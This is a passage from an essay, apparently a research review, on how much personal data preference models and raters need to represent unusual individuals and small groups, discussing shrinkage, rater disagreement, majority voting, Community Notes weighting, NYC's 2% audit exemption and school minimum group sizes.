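| Personal training data used | Accuracy, gender and leadership | Accuracy, trust in science | Macro-F1, trust in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (shared model) | 65.2% | 72.1% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 63.3% | 69.1% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 65.1% | 72.2% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 67.8% | 73.6% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 67.6% | 76.5% | 0.63 |
| 100% | 68.4% | 79.4% | 0.73 |

People had roughly 20 to 40 training answers each, so 10% is about two to four answers. With that little data, the personalised model was less accurate than the shared one on both surveys. Li and colleagues suggest training on so few examples adds bias and randomness.

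Every model, including the shared one, also received a written profile based on the person's demographics and some of her other answers. In an experiment with a different base model, removing the profile lowered the shared model's accuracy on the gender survey from 63.9% to 45.8%, but the best personalised model's accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 63.3%. The results at 10% therefore show the effect of adding a few answers to a fairly informative profile. They may also overstate how well the models work for people who answer few questions, because Li and colleagues used only the 200 people with the highest response rates in each survey.

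### Asking questions before the first reply

A system that has no history for a user (the cold-start problem) can ask her what she wants, but she will tolerate only a few questions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built CAPE, which learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. In one example, a user says she dislikes a conversational tone. CAPE infers that she may want formality and asks next about formal definitions, whereas it asks a user who likes a conversational tone about humour.

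The researchers tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and everyday reasoning questions. Each user cared about two to four of the 15 things CAPE could ask about. The researchers scored the final replies from 0, for a generic reply, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. After five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8 across the four subjects. A system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had the population's average preferences scored 75.5.

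Five answers closed only about a quarter of the gap between an average profile and a complete one. Selecting questions adaptively saved about one question compared with asking at random. Most of the benefit came from the learned connections between preferences. Without them, CAPE stayed close to the population average even as it asked more questions.

Asking questions doesn't help if the system ignores the answers. Bose and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to ask questions, and it averaged 68.5, lower than the system that asked none. On the mathematics problems, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

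CAPE's results probably overstate how well it works, because the simulated users answered consistently and Bose and colleagues left out any preference that fewer than three users held. This exclusion makes the statistics more reliable, but it removes the preferences that learned connections would be least able to predict.

### Evidence from people who have compared nothing

Some people leave evidence of their preferences without choosing between two replies, as PRISM participants did when they wrote instructions describing how they wanted an AI system to behave. Shenfeld and colleagues found that replies following these instructions beat standard replies 62% of the time, while replies fitted to five comparisons won 77% and those fitted to ten won 80%. However, language models supplied the comparisons and judged the replies. The result does not show whether Rosa would do better to answer five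 questions or to write one sentence asking for religious replies.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested P-GenRM on users of a question-and-answer site. They gave it three items from each person's history but no record of which replies that person preferred. P-GenRM then ranked six language models by how well their replies met users' needs in three subject areas. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.619 for a general-purpose model nearly 30 times its size. With six models ranked in three areas, that is the smallest difference the test can measure. The reference rankings came from other language models and combined the scores for many users, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model can infer what one person wants from unlabelled history.

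### Why it matters who else is in the data

A new user's weights are useful only if the system has learned the patterns correctly from other people. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (May 2026), Kang works out how varied those people must be.

Suppose the system misjudges how religious each reply is. This error affects its prediction for each user in proportion to the weight she gives religious content. If nobody in the data cares about religion, the error doesn't change how well the predictions match their choices, so no amount of data from these users will reveal it. Kang's condition is that users' weights vary enough to expose any error that could change which reply is best for someone.

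When the condition holds, a simple method that keeps acting on its best current estimate has a total error that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If it fails, total error grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for a broad class of methods. The proof assumes that every user's favourite reply beats her second choice by at least a fixed margin, so it does not cover people who are nearly indifferent between the two.

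Learning can still be slow when the condition is met. If 1% of users have a weight of 2 on religious content and the rest have 0, the average squared weight is 0.04, compared with 1 if everyone had a weight of 1 or −1. Answers from either population can reveal an error about religion, but the signal is 25 times weaker in the first. Kang's simulation had ten diverse users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user. Mistakes became rare well before the end, but the experiment does not show that a few answers are enough.

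The theorem also concerns a fixed set of users who are all in the data. Kang connects it to later users by analogy with transfer learning research, which studies when a model trained on some tasks can quickly learn a new one. The analogy is reasonable because if Rosa is the first user to care about religion, the system has had no chance to learn which replies would please her.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that patterns can carry over to new people. When they learned APLaud's shared patterns from people outside the test group, the best version's accuracy barely changed on the gender survey, from 68.3% to 68.6%, but fell from 79.7% to 76.4% on the science survey. Both groups came from the same surveys, so carrying patterns over was easier than it would be for a system trained on one country's users and offered in another.

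### Why there is no single number

The number of answers a person must give depends on several things at once. Suppose a developer wants to estimate Rosa's weights without any shrinkage, her true weight on every pattern is 1, and each question varies only one pattern. The standard formula for the precision of such estimates gives these approximate requirements:

| Patterns | Difference between the replies | Rosa's answers | Standard error allowed for each weight | Answers needed |
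|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Follow the model | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | Follow the model | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | Random a fifth of the time | 0.5 | 22 |
| 5 | 2 | Follow the model | 0.5 | 48 |
| 5 | 2 | Follow the model | 0.25 | 190 |

Starker choices halve the number of answers needed, and occasional careless clicks more than double it. Shrinkage would lower all of these figures but, as usual, would make the model less accurate for unusual people. If the patterns omit something Rosa cares about, none of the answer counts in the last column is enough to model her accurately.

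A developer who skips these calculations and raises the number of answers until average accuracy looks good may miss people for whom personalisation fails. Suppose a shared model is right 65% of the time for everyone, and a personalised one is right 73% of the time for nine users in ten but 50% for the tenth. Average accuracy rises to 70.7%, while a tenth of users get predictions no better than a coin flip. In Li and colleagues' science survey, using 60% of the personal data instead of 70% lowered accuracy by only 3 points, but macro-F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.50, which suggests the model became much worse at predicting uncommon answers.

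Zhang, Lin and colleagues checked for this problem by sorting the PRISM data into 50 clusters of similar preferences. P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% in the worst cluster to 75% in the best. The average across clusters was almost the same as the average across all judgments, so they conclude that the model does not favour the majority. But the clusters are too small to support much of a conclusion either way. Half had 105 judgments or fewer, so chance alone would make accuracy vary between clusters about as much as it did, and the test could easily have missed a small group that the model served badly.

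Developers can look for such people more directly by comparing the personalised and shared models for each user, much as Raj did for shrinkage, and reporting how many users are worse off. With only a few test answers per person, some of these apparent losses will be due to chance, so developers need enough answers from each person to test the model as well as train it.

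## Are people modelled badly because they say little or because they disagree?

A model may predict a person badly because she has given few answers or because her answers differ from other people's. A developer can ask her more questions in the first case, but in the second this may not help unless the model can also describe her views.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two explanations using 15 algorithms and 46 datasets of English texts that people had rated for qualities such as politeness, humour or hate speech. Prediction errors were larger for people who disagreed more with other raters, but not for people who gave few ratings.

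### Measuring disagreement and sparsity

The researchers used the training data to calculate two scores for each rater, disagreement and sparsity. Disagreement is the share of a text's other raters who rated it differently from her, averaged over the texts she rated. If three of the four other people who rated a joke gave it a different rating, her disagreement on that joke is 0.75. Sparsity is the share of texts in the dataset that she did not rate.

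Each algorithm predicted a held-back set of about 5% of the ratings. Some algorithms look for shared patterns in people's ratings, others combine a language model with a small network for each rater, and the simplest predict an average. Error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the square of the scale's range, so a miss of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100 counts as 0.04.

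The researchers then fitted this regression:

error = baseline + 0.025 × disagreement + 0.001 × sparsity + adjustment for the number of test ratings

The baseline is the usual error of one algorithm on one dataset, so the regression compares each rater only with others in the same dataset. Disagreement and sparsity are measured in standard deviations.

A rater whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher had an error 0.025 higher (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On the 100-point scale, that would turn a typical miss of 20 points into one of about 25. One standard deviation more sparsity was associated with an increase of 0.001, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.158). Even the upper end of the confidence interval for sparsity, 0.003, is about an eighth of the estimate for disagreement. No single family of algorithms accounted for either result.

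Part of the result for disagreement is expected, because an algorithm that predicts the average will almost by definition make larger errors for people far from that average. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the averaging algorithms, which is more informative because the other algorithms could learn from each rater's own answers.

The disagreement score is also high for both unusual and careless people. Suppose that on every text, 80% of raters give one yes-or-no answer and 20% give the other. Someone who always sides with the 20% disagrees with about 80% of the other raters, and someone who flips a coin disagrees with about 50%. A good model could learn to predict the first person perfectly, but no model can predict the coin flips. The regression does not show how much of the 0.025 comes from each kind of person.

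Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who build datasets could get more accurate models by writing guidelines that increase agreement among raters. This makes sense if raters misunderstand the task. But if they hold different views, the guidelines would improve accuracy by discouraging the answers that the model finds hard to predict.

### Whom the comparison leaves out

The finding about sparsity is weak evidence about people who give very few answers. The researchers kept at least one rating from every rater and every text in the training data, so someone who gave only one rating could never appear in the test. The regression also gives more weight to raters with more test ratings, so someone with 200 ratings counts on average at least 50 times as much as someone with four.

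"Sparse" also means very different things in different datasets. In the Gab Hate Corpus, 18 raters averaged more than 1,700 ratings each, so even a quiet rater may have given hundreds. In ten datasets about emotions, raters averaged 1.7 ratings each, so nearly every rater had given very few. In eight other datasets, every rater rated every text, so raters differed in sparsity only because of which ratings the researchers happened to hold back.

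### Why deleting answers can still do harm

Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that people who withhold ratings for privacy are unlikely to get much worse predictions, though they acknowledge that a correlational study can't confirm this. Experiments that reduce a person's data are a reason for more caution. APLaud became less accurate than a shared model when it had only a tenth of each person's training answers. Cai and colleagues varied the number of examples from each new user and found that their method's advantage over its rivals grew with more examples.

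These experiments vary the amount of data from the same people, whereas Lowmanstone and colleagues compare different people. The two kinds of evidence are compatible because the average already predicts a typical person well. Rosa is not typical, since her preference for religious content is 1.5 and the population mean is 0. The table gives the expected squared error in predicting a person's next rating with shrinkage. Each error includes 1.00 from noise in the rating itself.

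| Person | Ten answers | Two answers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly average preference | 1.05 | 1.06 | Less than 1% |
| Rosa | 1.23 | 2.06 | 67% |
| Average over the population | 1.07 | 1.17 | 9% |

Losing eight answers hardly affects how well a system models the average person, but it greatly affects how well it models Rosa. A study of the whole population would find a modest effect, and might find none if people with few answers were more typical than people with many.

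The regression has no term for the combination of sparsity and disagreement, so it estimates one effect of sparsity for everyone. It therefore cannot show whether having few answers reduces accuracy more for people with unusual views, as the shrinkage formula predicts. Researchers could test this using the 14 of the 46 datasets in which raters average more than 100 ratings each. They could delete some of those ratings at random, retrain the algorithms, and check whether accuracy falls more for people who disagree more. Until someone does this, a person with unusual views has little reason to assume that she can withhold answers without being modelled less accurately.

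### Giving more weight to users the model predicts badly

A developer could try to help unusual people by making their errors count for more in training, as Cai and colleagues do in Meta Reward Modeling. It first adjusts its shared starting mixture of scoring functions to each user with a tenth of her comparisons, then predicts the rest. Her loss measures how badly those predictions went. The method then changes the starting mixture and the scoring functions to reduce the users' losses, after multiplying each user's loss by a weight:

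weight = 1 / (1 + e^−((loss − threshold) / 0.5))

The threshold is the median loss among the users in the current batch. If the median is 0.7, a user with a loss of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.35 and one with a loss of 1.2 gets 0.73, so the badly predicted user counts about twice as much.

The overall gains were small. On PRISM, the best version predicted 65.2% of new users' choices, compared with 64.2% for a single shared model. Cai and colleagues also tested *LoRe*, which had beaten a shared model by ten points in the *LoRe* paper's own experiment on PRISM. Over 20 random divisions of the data, *LoRe* averaged 63.1% on new users, slightly worse than the shared model.

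They then ranked users by how accurately the model predicted their choices and looked at those at the bottom. The table compares Meta Reward Modeling with and without the extra weight for badly predicted users. The last column is a calculation of what chance alone would produce if the model were right 65% of the time for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, about half of PRISM's median of 19.

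| New users on PRISM | With extra weight | Without extra weight | Luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 37% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 44% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 53% |
| Everyone | 64.9% | 64.5% | 65% |

The extra weight raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of people by only 0.7 points, which was still well below the 50% expected from guessing. The last column shows that a model could produce almost the same figures while serving everyone equally well, because some people will have several wrong predictions by chance. Cai and colleagues, however, take such low scores as a sign that existing methods struggle with atypical users.

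Luck matters much less on Reddit TL;DR, which has nearly 2,000 test judgments per worker. Meta Reward Modeling again did better than the other methods for the worst-served workers. But all 40 workers were prolific, so the result doesn't show what happens to unusual people who say little.

More emphasis on badly predicted users did not help them further. When Cai and colleagues focused training on the hardest tenth of users instead of the hardest half, accuracy fell for users overall and for the worst-served tenth. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. Careless users may also have contributed, since the hard-to-learn group includes anyone with "unique or inconsistent feedback".

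### Telling an unusual rater from a careless one

X's Community Notes uses agreement as a sign of reliability. In September 2022 it introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a contributor's ratings match the final verdicts and falls when they don't. Contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

This gives people with minority views a reason to hide them. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed raters' viewpoints from X's public data and found that the share on the minority side fell from 41.6% before the change to 36.2% after it. Raters who were active before the change moved toward the majority, while newcomers barely moved. Relative to other raters, minority raters also reduced the share of their activity that went to controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points.

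These patterns are consistent with people adjusting their ratings to protect their scores, but they do not prove it. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, which could also have changed how people rated. If people did adjust their ratings to protect their scores, checking for agreement damages the evidence a developer needs, because an unusual person who imitates the majority no longer looks unusual.

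Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are after accounting for their viewpoint. Their method fits X's usual model, calculates each rater's average squared error, gives each rater a weight of 1 divided by that error, and fits the model again.

Suppose Nadia holds a minority viewpoint and rates consistently. The model predicts 0.9 when she marks a note helpful (1) and 0.1 when she marks it not helpful (0). Her average squared error is 0.01, so her weight is 100. For someone who flips a coin between the two ratings, the best prediction is always 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25 and the weight is 4. Both may often disagree with the final verdicts, but Nadia has 25 times as much influence.

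On ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, the method lowered the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The much larger fall in the median suggests that predictions improved mostly where they were already fairly good, and that large errors remained.

Predictability is also a poor guide to whether a rater judges notes well. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that a partisan who approves every note from her own side is highly predictable, as is someone who calls every note helpful. When they calculated weights based on predictability from X's data, the weights rose sharply as raters' viewpoints became more extreme.

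Their alternative gives each rater a sensitivity to quality, ρ:

predicted rating = μ + generosity of the rater + ρ × helpfulness of the note + (viewpoint of the rater × viewpoint of the note)

X's usual model sets ρ to 1 for everyone. In the new model, ρ is high if a rater tends to score good notes above bad ones after the algorithm has accounted for her generosity and viewpoint. Raters with a higher ρ have more influence on the estimates of helpfulness.

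Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings per note to match the usual model's accuracy, though they measured accuracy against each model's own later estimates. They also replaced the ratings of 1,000 people with purely partisan votes, random votes or constant approval. These people had an average ρ of 0.48, compared with 1.00 for everyone else. Among real raters, ρ was only weakly related to how extreme a person's viewpoint was.

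The method works less well for people who have given few ratings. Goyal and colleagues split each rater's history in half and estimated the rater's sensitivity to quality from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. The experiment with replaced ratings included only people with at least 50 ratings. Alimohammadi and colleagues' weights have a similar weakness, even though they keep Community Notes' minimum of ten ratings. With ten ratings, the estimate of a rater's average squared error can easily be a third of the true figure or twice it.

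A developer must therefore decide how much influence people should have before the data show whether they are reliable. Goyal and colleagues shrink ρ toward 1, so a newcomer starts with normal influence and loses it only if her ratings seem unrelated to quality. They note that a developer could instead shrink it toward 0, so that people gain influence only as their ratings show they are reliable. With their settings, and assuming that notes' helpfulness scores are typically 0.2 from zero, a perfectly reliable rater would have a ρ of about 0.16 after ten ratings and 0.65 after 100. Shrinking toward 0 would make manipulation harder, but, like a gradual minimum-data rule, it would also give less influence to people who have rated few notes.

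Both methods can still treat an unusual person as a careless one. Suppose Ines uses a screen reader and marks down any note whose only source is a screenshot, which she can't read. She is consistent, but X's model places people on a single scale of viewpoints that doesn't capture accessibility. Her ratings therefore look erratic under the model, and Alimohammadi and colleagues' method would give her a low weight. Goyal and colleagues' method would do the same if other raters ignored the problem, because the model learned its helpfulness scores mostly from their ratings, and hers would not follow those scores.

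Goyal and colleagues reply that someone who spots a flaw others have missed will gain influence once later ratings prove her right. This is reasonable for factual errors, which other people may come to recognise, but it helps Ines much less, since a note can remain useless to her however many people find it helpful. They also defend unequal influence because Community Notes gathers information and is not a vote. That defence does not apply to matters of preference, such as how a chatbot should console the bereaved.

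Repeat ratings would help here, because Ines would mark down the same notes again. Neither method uses them, but before reducing the influence of people whose answers the model predicts badly, a developer could collect a few repeat ratings from them.

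## What happens to groups with few members in the data?

Repeat ratings from Ines, who uses a screen reader, could show that her view is stable, but not whether other screen-reader users share it. To find that out, a developer needs answers from enough of them.

Suppose 1,000 raters say whether a chatbot should always describe images in words, and 20 of them use screen readers. If the raters are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about

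1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who say yes and n is the number of people who answer. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is 3 percentage points for all 1,000 raters and 22 points for the 20 screen-reader users. If 12 of the 20 say yes, support among screen-reader users in general could be below 40% or above 80%.

A group's margin of error depends on how many of its members answer, not on their share of the sample. Measuring screen-reader users as precisely as the whole sample of 1,000 would take 1,000 of them, and a developer who recruits at random would need about 50,000 raters to find that many. Even a margin of 10 points would take 96 screen-reader users, which means recruiting about 4,800 raters.

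### When no member of the group sees an item

Raters who produce training data rarely all judge the same items. The table shows what happens when 10% of raters belong to a group and a developer assigns raters to items at random.

| Raters per item | Items with no member | Items with two or more members | Items where members are the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 59% | 8% | 0.9% |
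| 15 | 21% | 45% | 0.003% |

With five raters per item, the data contain nothing about what a small group thinks of most items. When only one member rated an item, nobody can check whether her answer was a mistake.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested how many ratings it takes to recover a minority's view when some raters are careless. Its method assumes that each group has one correct label for each item. A rater either gives her group's label or "spams", answering from habit regardless of the item. The method estimates the groups' labels and each rater's reliability together, so a rater who often contradicts the majority but agrees with her own group still counts as reliable.

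The tests of NUTMEG used simulated data from 150 raters and 500 items, each with two possible labels. In the first test, a fifth of the raters belonged to the minority and each item had five ratings. Standard methods, which look for a single correct label, recovered the minority's labels less accurately as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG stayed fairly accurate for both groups, although its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the rate of spam rose from zero to 25%.

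The second test varied the size of the minority while keeping spam at 10% and disagreement between the groups at a fifth of the items. NUTMEG needed five ratings per item to recover the labels of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, and would have needed more than 15 for a 10% minority. In both cases, an average item gets about 1.5 ratings from the minority, so accuracy seems to depend mainly on how many ratings come from the group. Ivey and colleagues therefore advise developers to make sure each group rates enough items, rather than simply collecting more ratings.

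Copying the majority's label every time would have been 80% accurate, because the groups agreed on four fifths of the items. NUTMEG's 92% is only 12 percentage points better. If all of its mistakes fell on the items that divided the groups, it labeled only 60% of those correctly.

Many of these mistakes probably come from items that no minority rater saw. NUTMEG can infer the minority's label for such an item from how the minority labelled other items that the majority gave the same label. Since the groups usually agree, this will normally produce the majority's label. With a 10% minority and five ratings per item, this inference alone would mislabel about 12% of items (59% × 20%), even if no rater were careless.

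A developer could avoid the gaps by assigning two minority raters to every item. In a pool of 150 raters with 15 from the minority, each minority rater would then have to judge 67 items, while everyone else judged 11. Every item would have ratings from the group, but those ratings would still come from only 15 people, a sample that estimates the group's views with a margin of error of 25 points.

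Ivey and colleagues also tried NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. For politeness, models trained on its labels predicted each group's answers better than models trained on standard labels, but for offensiveness they were not significantly better. Before training, the researchers removed every group that had supplied 5% or less of the ratings, so the results do not show how well NUTMEG, which is designed to preserve minority views, works for the smallest groups.

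### Tracing disagreement to a group

A developer may see that raters are divided without knowing which groups are on each side. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied this problem with a measure of polarization based on the height of a second peak in the ratings. Suppose five of nine raters give a comment 1 out of 5 for toxicity and the other four give it 5. The second peak is four fifths as high as the first, so polarization is 0.8. Ratings with a single peak score 0. If men and women are each united but disagree with each other, polarization will be high overall and low within each group.

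Estimates became more reliable as Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos added raters, but improved little beyond 20 per comment, so they conclude that 20 are enough. That conclusion rests mainly on DICES, a pair of datasets in which at least 69 people rated each chatbot conversation. Their other two datasets have only about five raters per comment, and they acknowledge that the figure of 20 may not apply elsewhere.

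Twenty raters are also too few for a small group, because the measure requires at least three ratings from the group. Twenty randomly chosen raters would include three or more members of a group that makes up 10% of raters only 32% of the time. For a 2% group, a comment would need 150 raters to get ratings from three members on average.

Pooling ratings from different comments would not solve this. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, pooling their ratings of both comments makes each group look divided within itself. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore measure polarization on each comment separately and then average the scores.

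The paper's highest score for any group, 0.53, is for transgender raters in a dataset of toxic comments, and it is based on only 31 cases. The paper interprets a positive score as disagreement with other raters. However, its formula gives a positive score to a group whose members are more divided than a random group of the same size. The result may therefore mean that transgender raters disagreed with one another, which would call for a different response from a developer.

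### What a majority vote removes

More raters per item make it easier to learn what a small group thinks, but also make the group more likely to lose a majority vote. Members of a 10% group outnumber everyone else on 0.9% of items when each item has five raters, and on about 0.003% when each has 15.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what majority voting discards in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on about half of the posts, and in 43% of the test posts with disagreement, they were divided only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. A majority vote gives each of these posts one definite label.

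A model trained on the majority labels correctly labelled 80% of posts on which the raters agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed. Training on the proportions of each label instead made no significant difference. The researchers then gave the model a separate output for each of 106 raters who had each labelled at least 50 training posts. Accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%, although the model was less confident when it made mistakes about hateful and offensive posts. A likely reason for the fall, which the researchers acknowledge, is that averaging the 106 outputs to get a prediction may have removed the minority's views again.

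HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words that had influenced them. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, the two raters had highlighted substantially overlapping words. They had apparently noticed the same things and judged them differently, so carelessness does not easily explain the disagreement.

The study can't show whose values the vote removed, because HateXplain has no information about raters' backgrounds. The dissenter in a 2–1 vote may belong to the group the post attacks, apply an unusually strict standard for hate, or have misread the post. Accuracy against a majority label doesn't help either, since it would mark a model wrong for giving the minority's answer.

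Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that people from the communities a post targets help judge it. They note that these raters would read large amounts of abuse directed at people like them, and therefore want participation to be optional and properly paid, with content warnings and mental-health support. A developer who tries to fill gaps by giving a few minority raters many more items would make this burden worse.

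### Extra weight compared with more members

A developer who has already collected the data can count each member of a small group more heavily. This corrects a bias only if the group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the population. If screen-reader users are 10% of the people the chatbot serves but only 2% of the raters, raising their combined weight to 10% makes up for recruiting too few of them. If they are also 2% of users, the extra weight deliberately gives them more say than their share of users would, perhaps because the question affects them more.

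Either way, the 20 people share 10% of the weight and the other 980 share 90%, so each of the 20 counts about 5.4 times as much as anyone else. Statisticians measure the cost with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise result:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For these weights, it is about 754. The developer has paid 1,000 people and gets the precision of 754.

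| Raters | Group's share of the weight | Effective sample | Margin for everyone | Margin for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 members, 980 others | 2% | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 22 points |
| 20 members, 980 others | 10% | 754 | 3.6 points | 22 points |
| 100 members, 900 others | 10% | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 10 points |
| 100 members, 900 others | 2% | 934 | 3.2 points | 10 points |

This loss of precision can be worth accepting. Suppose the group really is 10% of users, and 80% of its members want image descriptions, compared with 40% of other users. True support is then 44%, but the survey would give 41% on average without extra weight. Extra weight removes this three-point error and adds only half a point to the margin of error.

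Giving a small group's answers more weight leaves the group's own margin of error at 22 points and increases the effect of careless answers. If two of the 20 members click carelessly, their answers make up 1% of the total instead of 0.2%.

Recruiting more members avoids both problems. It also lets the developer decide separately how well to measure a group and how much influence to give it. In the last row of the table, the developer recruits 100 members to learn what they think, then reduces their combined weight to their true share of the population, losing little precision. But members of small groups are hard to find. A developer who screened people at random would have to contact about 5,000 to find 100 members of a 2% group.

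Ali and colleagues recruited raters, aiming to balance gender, political views, age, ethnicity and country, and used equal numbers of ratings from each group when they compared models trained on different groups. Members of the same group still often disagreed. Agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A study that recruits enough Black raters can estimate their average view accurately, but many of them will not share that view.

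### New York's 2% rule

Some laws require organisations to examine small groups and then exempt the smallest. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The detailed requirements are in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

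impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

The auditor may leave a category out of this calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that this exemption comes from the department's rules, not the law itself.

An example in the department's notice shows the case for and against the exemption. Of 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects seven of them. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the lowest of the 14 combined categories and falls below 0.8, a common benchmark for possible discrimination. The auditor could leave this ratio out because the women are only 0.7% of applicants. But if the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90, the fourth highest, so the low ratio may reflect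 discrimination or a chance difference of one selection.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who run an auditing company, want the city to abolish the exemption for small categories. They report that auditors justify exclusions by saying the categories are too small for meaningful statistical analysis. According to their census figures, the exemption could affect about 346,000 New Yorkers, who belong to combinations of sex and race that each make up less than 2% of the city's population. People of two or more races are about 3% of residents, but the men and women in this group each make up less than 2%. The rule applies to applicants, not residents, so the exclusions in any one audit may differ.

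A category's share of applicants is a poor measure of whether its results are reliable, though reliability is a good reason to be careful with 17 people. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, said in a comment published on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page that it had received 368,536 applications in one year. In an audit of that size, the exemption could cover a category with more than 7,000 applications, enough to measure a selection rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. In the notice's other example, with 168 applicants, a category of four people is too large to exclude.

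The department added the exemption after a round of public comments, some of which raised concerns about small samples, but its notice does not explain why it chose 2%. The same percentage appears in federal hiring guidelines, under which employers should keep records on each racial group that makes up more than 2% of the local labour force (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). The notice doesn't mention the hiring threshold.

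The exemption also doesn't protect applicants' privacy. When an auditor leaves out a category, the employer must still publish the reason, the number of applicants and their selection rate. A reader who sees that the tool selected 41.2% of 17 women can calculate that it selected seven, and can divide that rate by the highest rate to find the missing ratio. The exemption therefore hides less than its critics suggest, as long as employers publish what the rule requires.

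### Minimum group sizes in American schools

In the United States, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires states to report test results separately for groups such as racial minorities and pupils with disabilities, so that a good school average can't hide a group the school is failing. States don't have to report a group's results when the group is too small "to yield statistically reliable information" or when the results would identify individual pupils. Each state sets its own minimum group size, and these range from 5 to 30 pupils, according to *Investigating the Relationship Between Sample Size and Reliability* (Shear, Whitfield and Nath, 2025).

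Privacy is one reason to set a minimum group size for reporting results. If a school has three Native American pupils and reports that none of them passed mathematics, it has published each child's result. But privacy justifies only a low minimum. In Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light*, the economist Nora Gordon cites federal guidance that 10 pupils are enough to protect privacy, and argues that the choice between a minimum of 10 and a minimum of 30 is about reliability.

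The minimum group size decides whether schools answer for a large number of children. Gordon used enrolment data for 2014–15 from 26,710 elementary schools. If schools assessed each racial group separately in each year group, a minimum of 10 pupils would leave out 11% of Black third-graders, a minimum of 20 would leave out 25%, and a minimum of 30 would leave out 39%, along with 76% of Native American third-graders. *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (2018), from the education advocacy group All4Ed, reports that Ohio brought another 20,000 pupils with disabilities into its accountability system when it lowered its minimum from 30 to 15.

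Shear and colleagues explain that in Colorado, pupils in a group below the minimum size still contribute to the school's overall rating. But the school does not model them as a group, and the group's results cannot trigger any action of their own.

Lower minimums produce less reliable results. Shear and colleagues define reliability as the share of the variation between schools' averages that reflects lasting differences and not chance:

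reliability = (n × c) / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Here n is the number of pupils, and c is the share of the variation in individual pupils' results that comes from differences between schools. This is equivalent to the best weight on a rater's own answers under shrinkage, with a school's pupils in place of the rater's answers.

For the progress of pupils with disabilities in Colorado's elementary schools, c is about 0.05. The state's minimum for reporting progress is 20 pupils, which gives a reliability of 0.51 but allows only 181 schools to report. A minimum of ten would let 679 schools report, but reliability at the minimum would fall to 0.34, so about two thirds of the differences between schools with ten such pupils would be due to chance.

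When a school has tested all ten of its pupils with disabilities, there is no sampling error in how those ten did this year. But if the question is how well the school teaches pupils with disabilities, the ten are in effect a sample, because next year's pupils will be different. Similarly, twenty raters' answers describe their own views without sampling error, but a developer usually wants to know about the thousands of users they stand in for.

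A state can also publish how many pupils its minimum leaves out. An earlier federal rule in the Code of Federal Regulations required states to report the number and percentage of pupils excluded from school-level accountability.

### What combining small groups hides

States can keep a high minimum and still include more children by pooling them. In one of Gordon's examples, a school has 20 Hispanic pupils in third grade, 15 in fourth and 9 in fifth. No grade reaches a minimum of 30, but the three together have 44. Gordon calculated how much different kinds of pooling would help when the minimum is 30.

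| Third-graders left out | No pooling | Three year groups together | Two years of data together | Four racial groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 12% | 18% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 76% | 56% | 61% | 37% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 77% | 52% | 59% | 15% |

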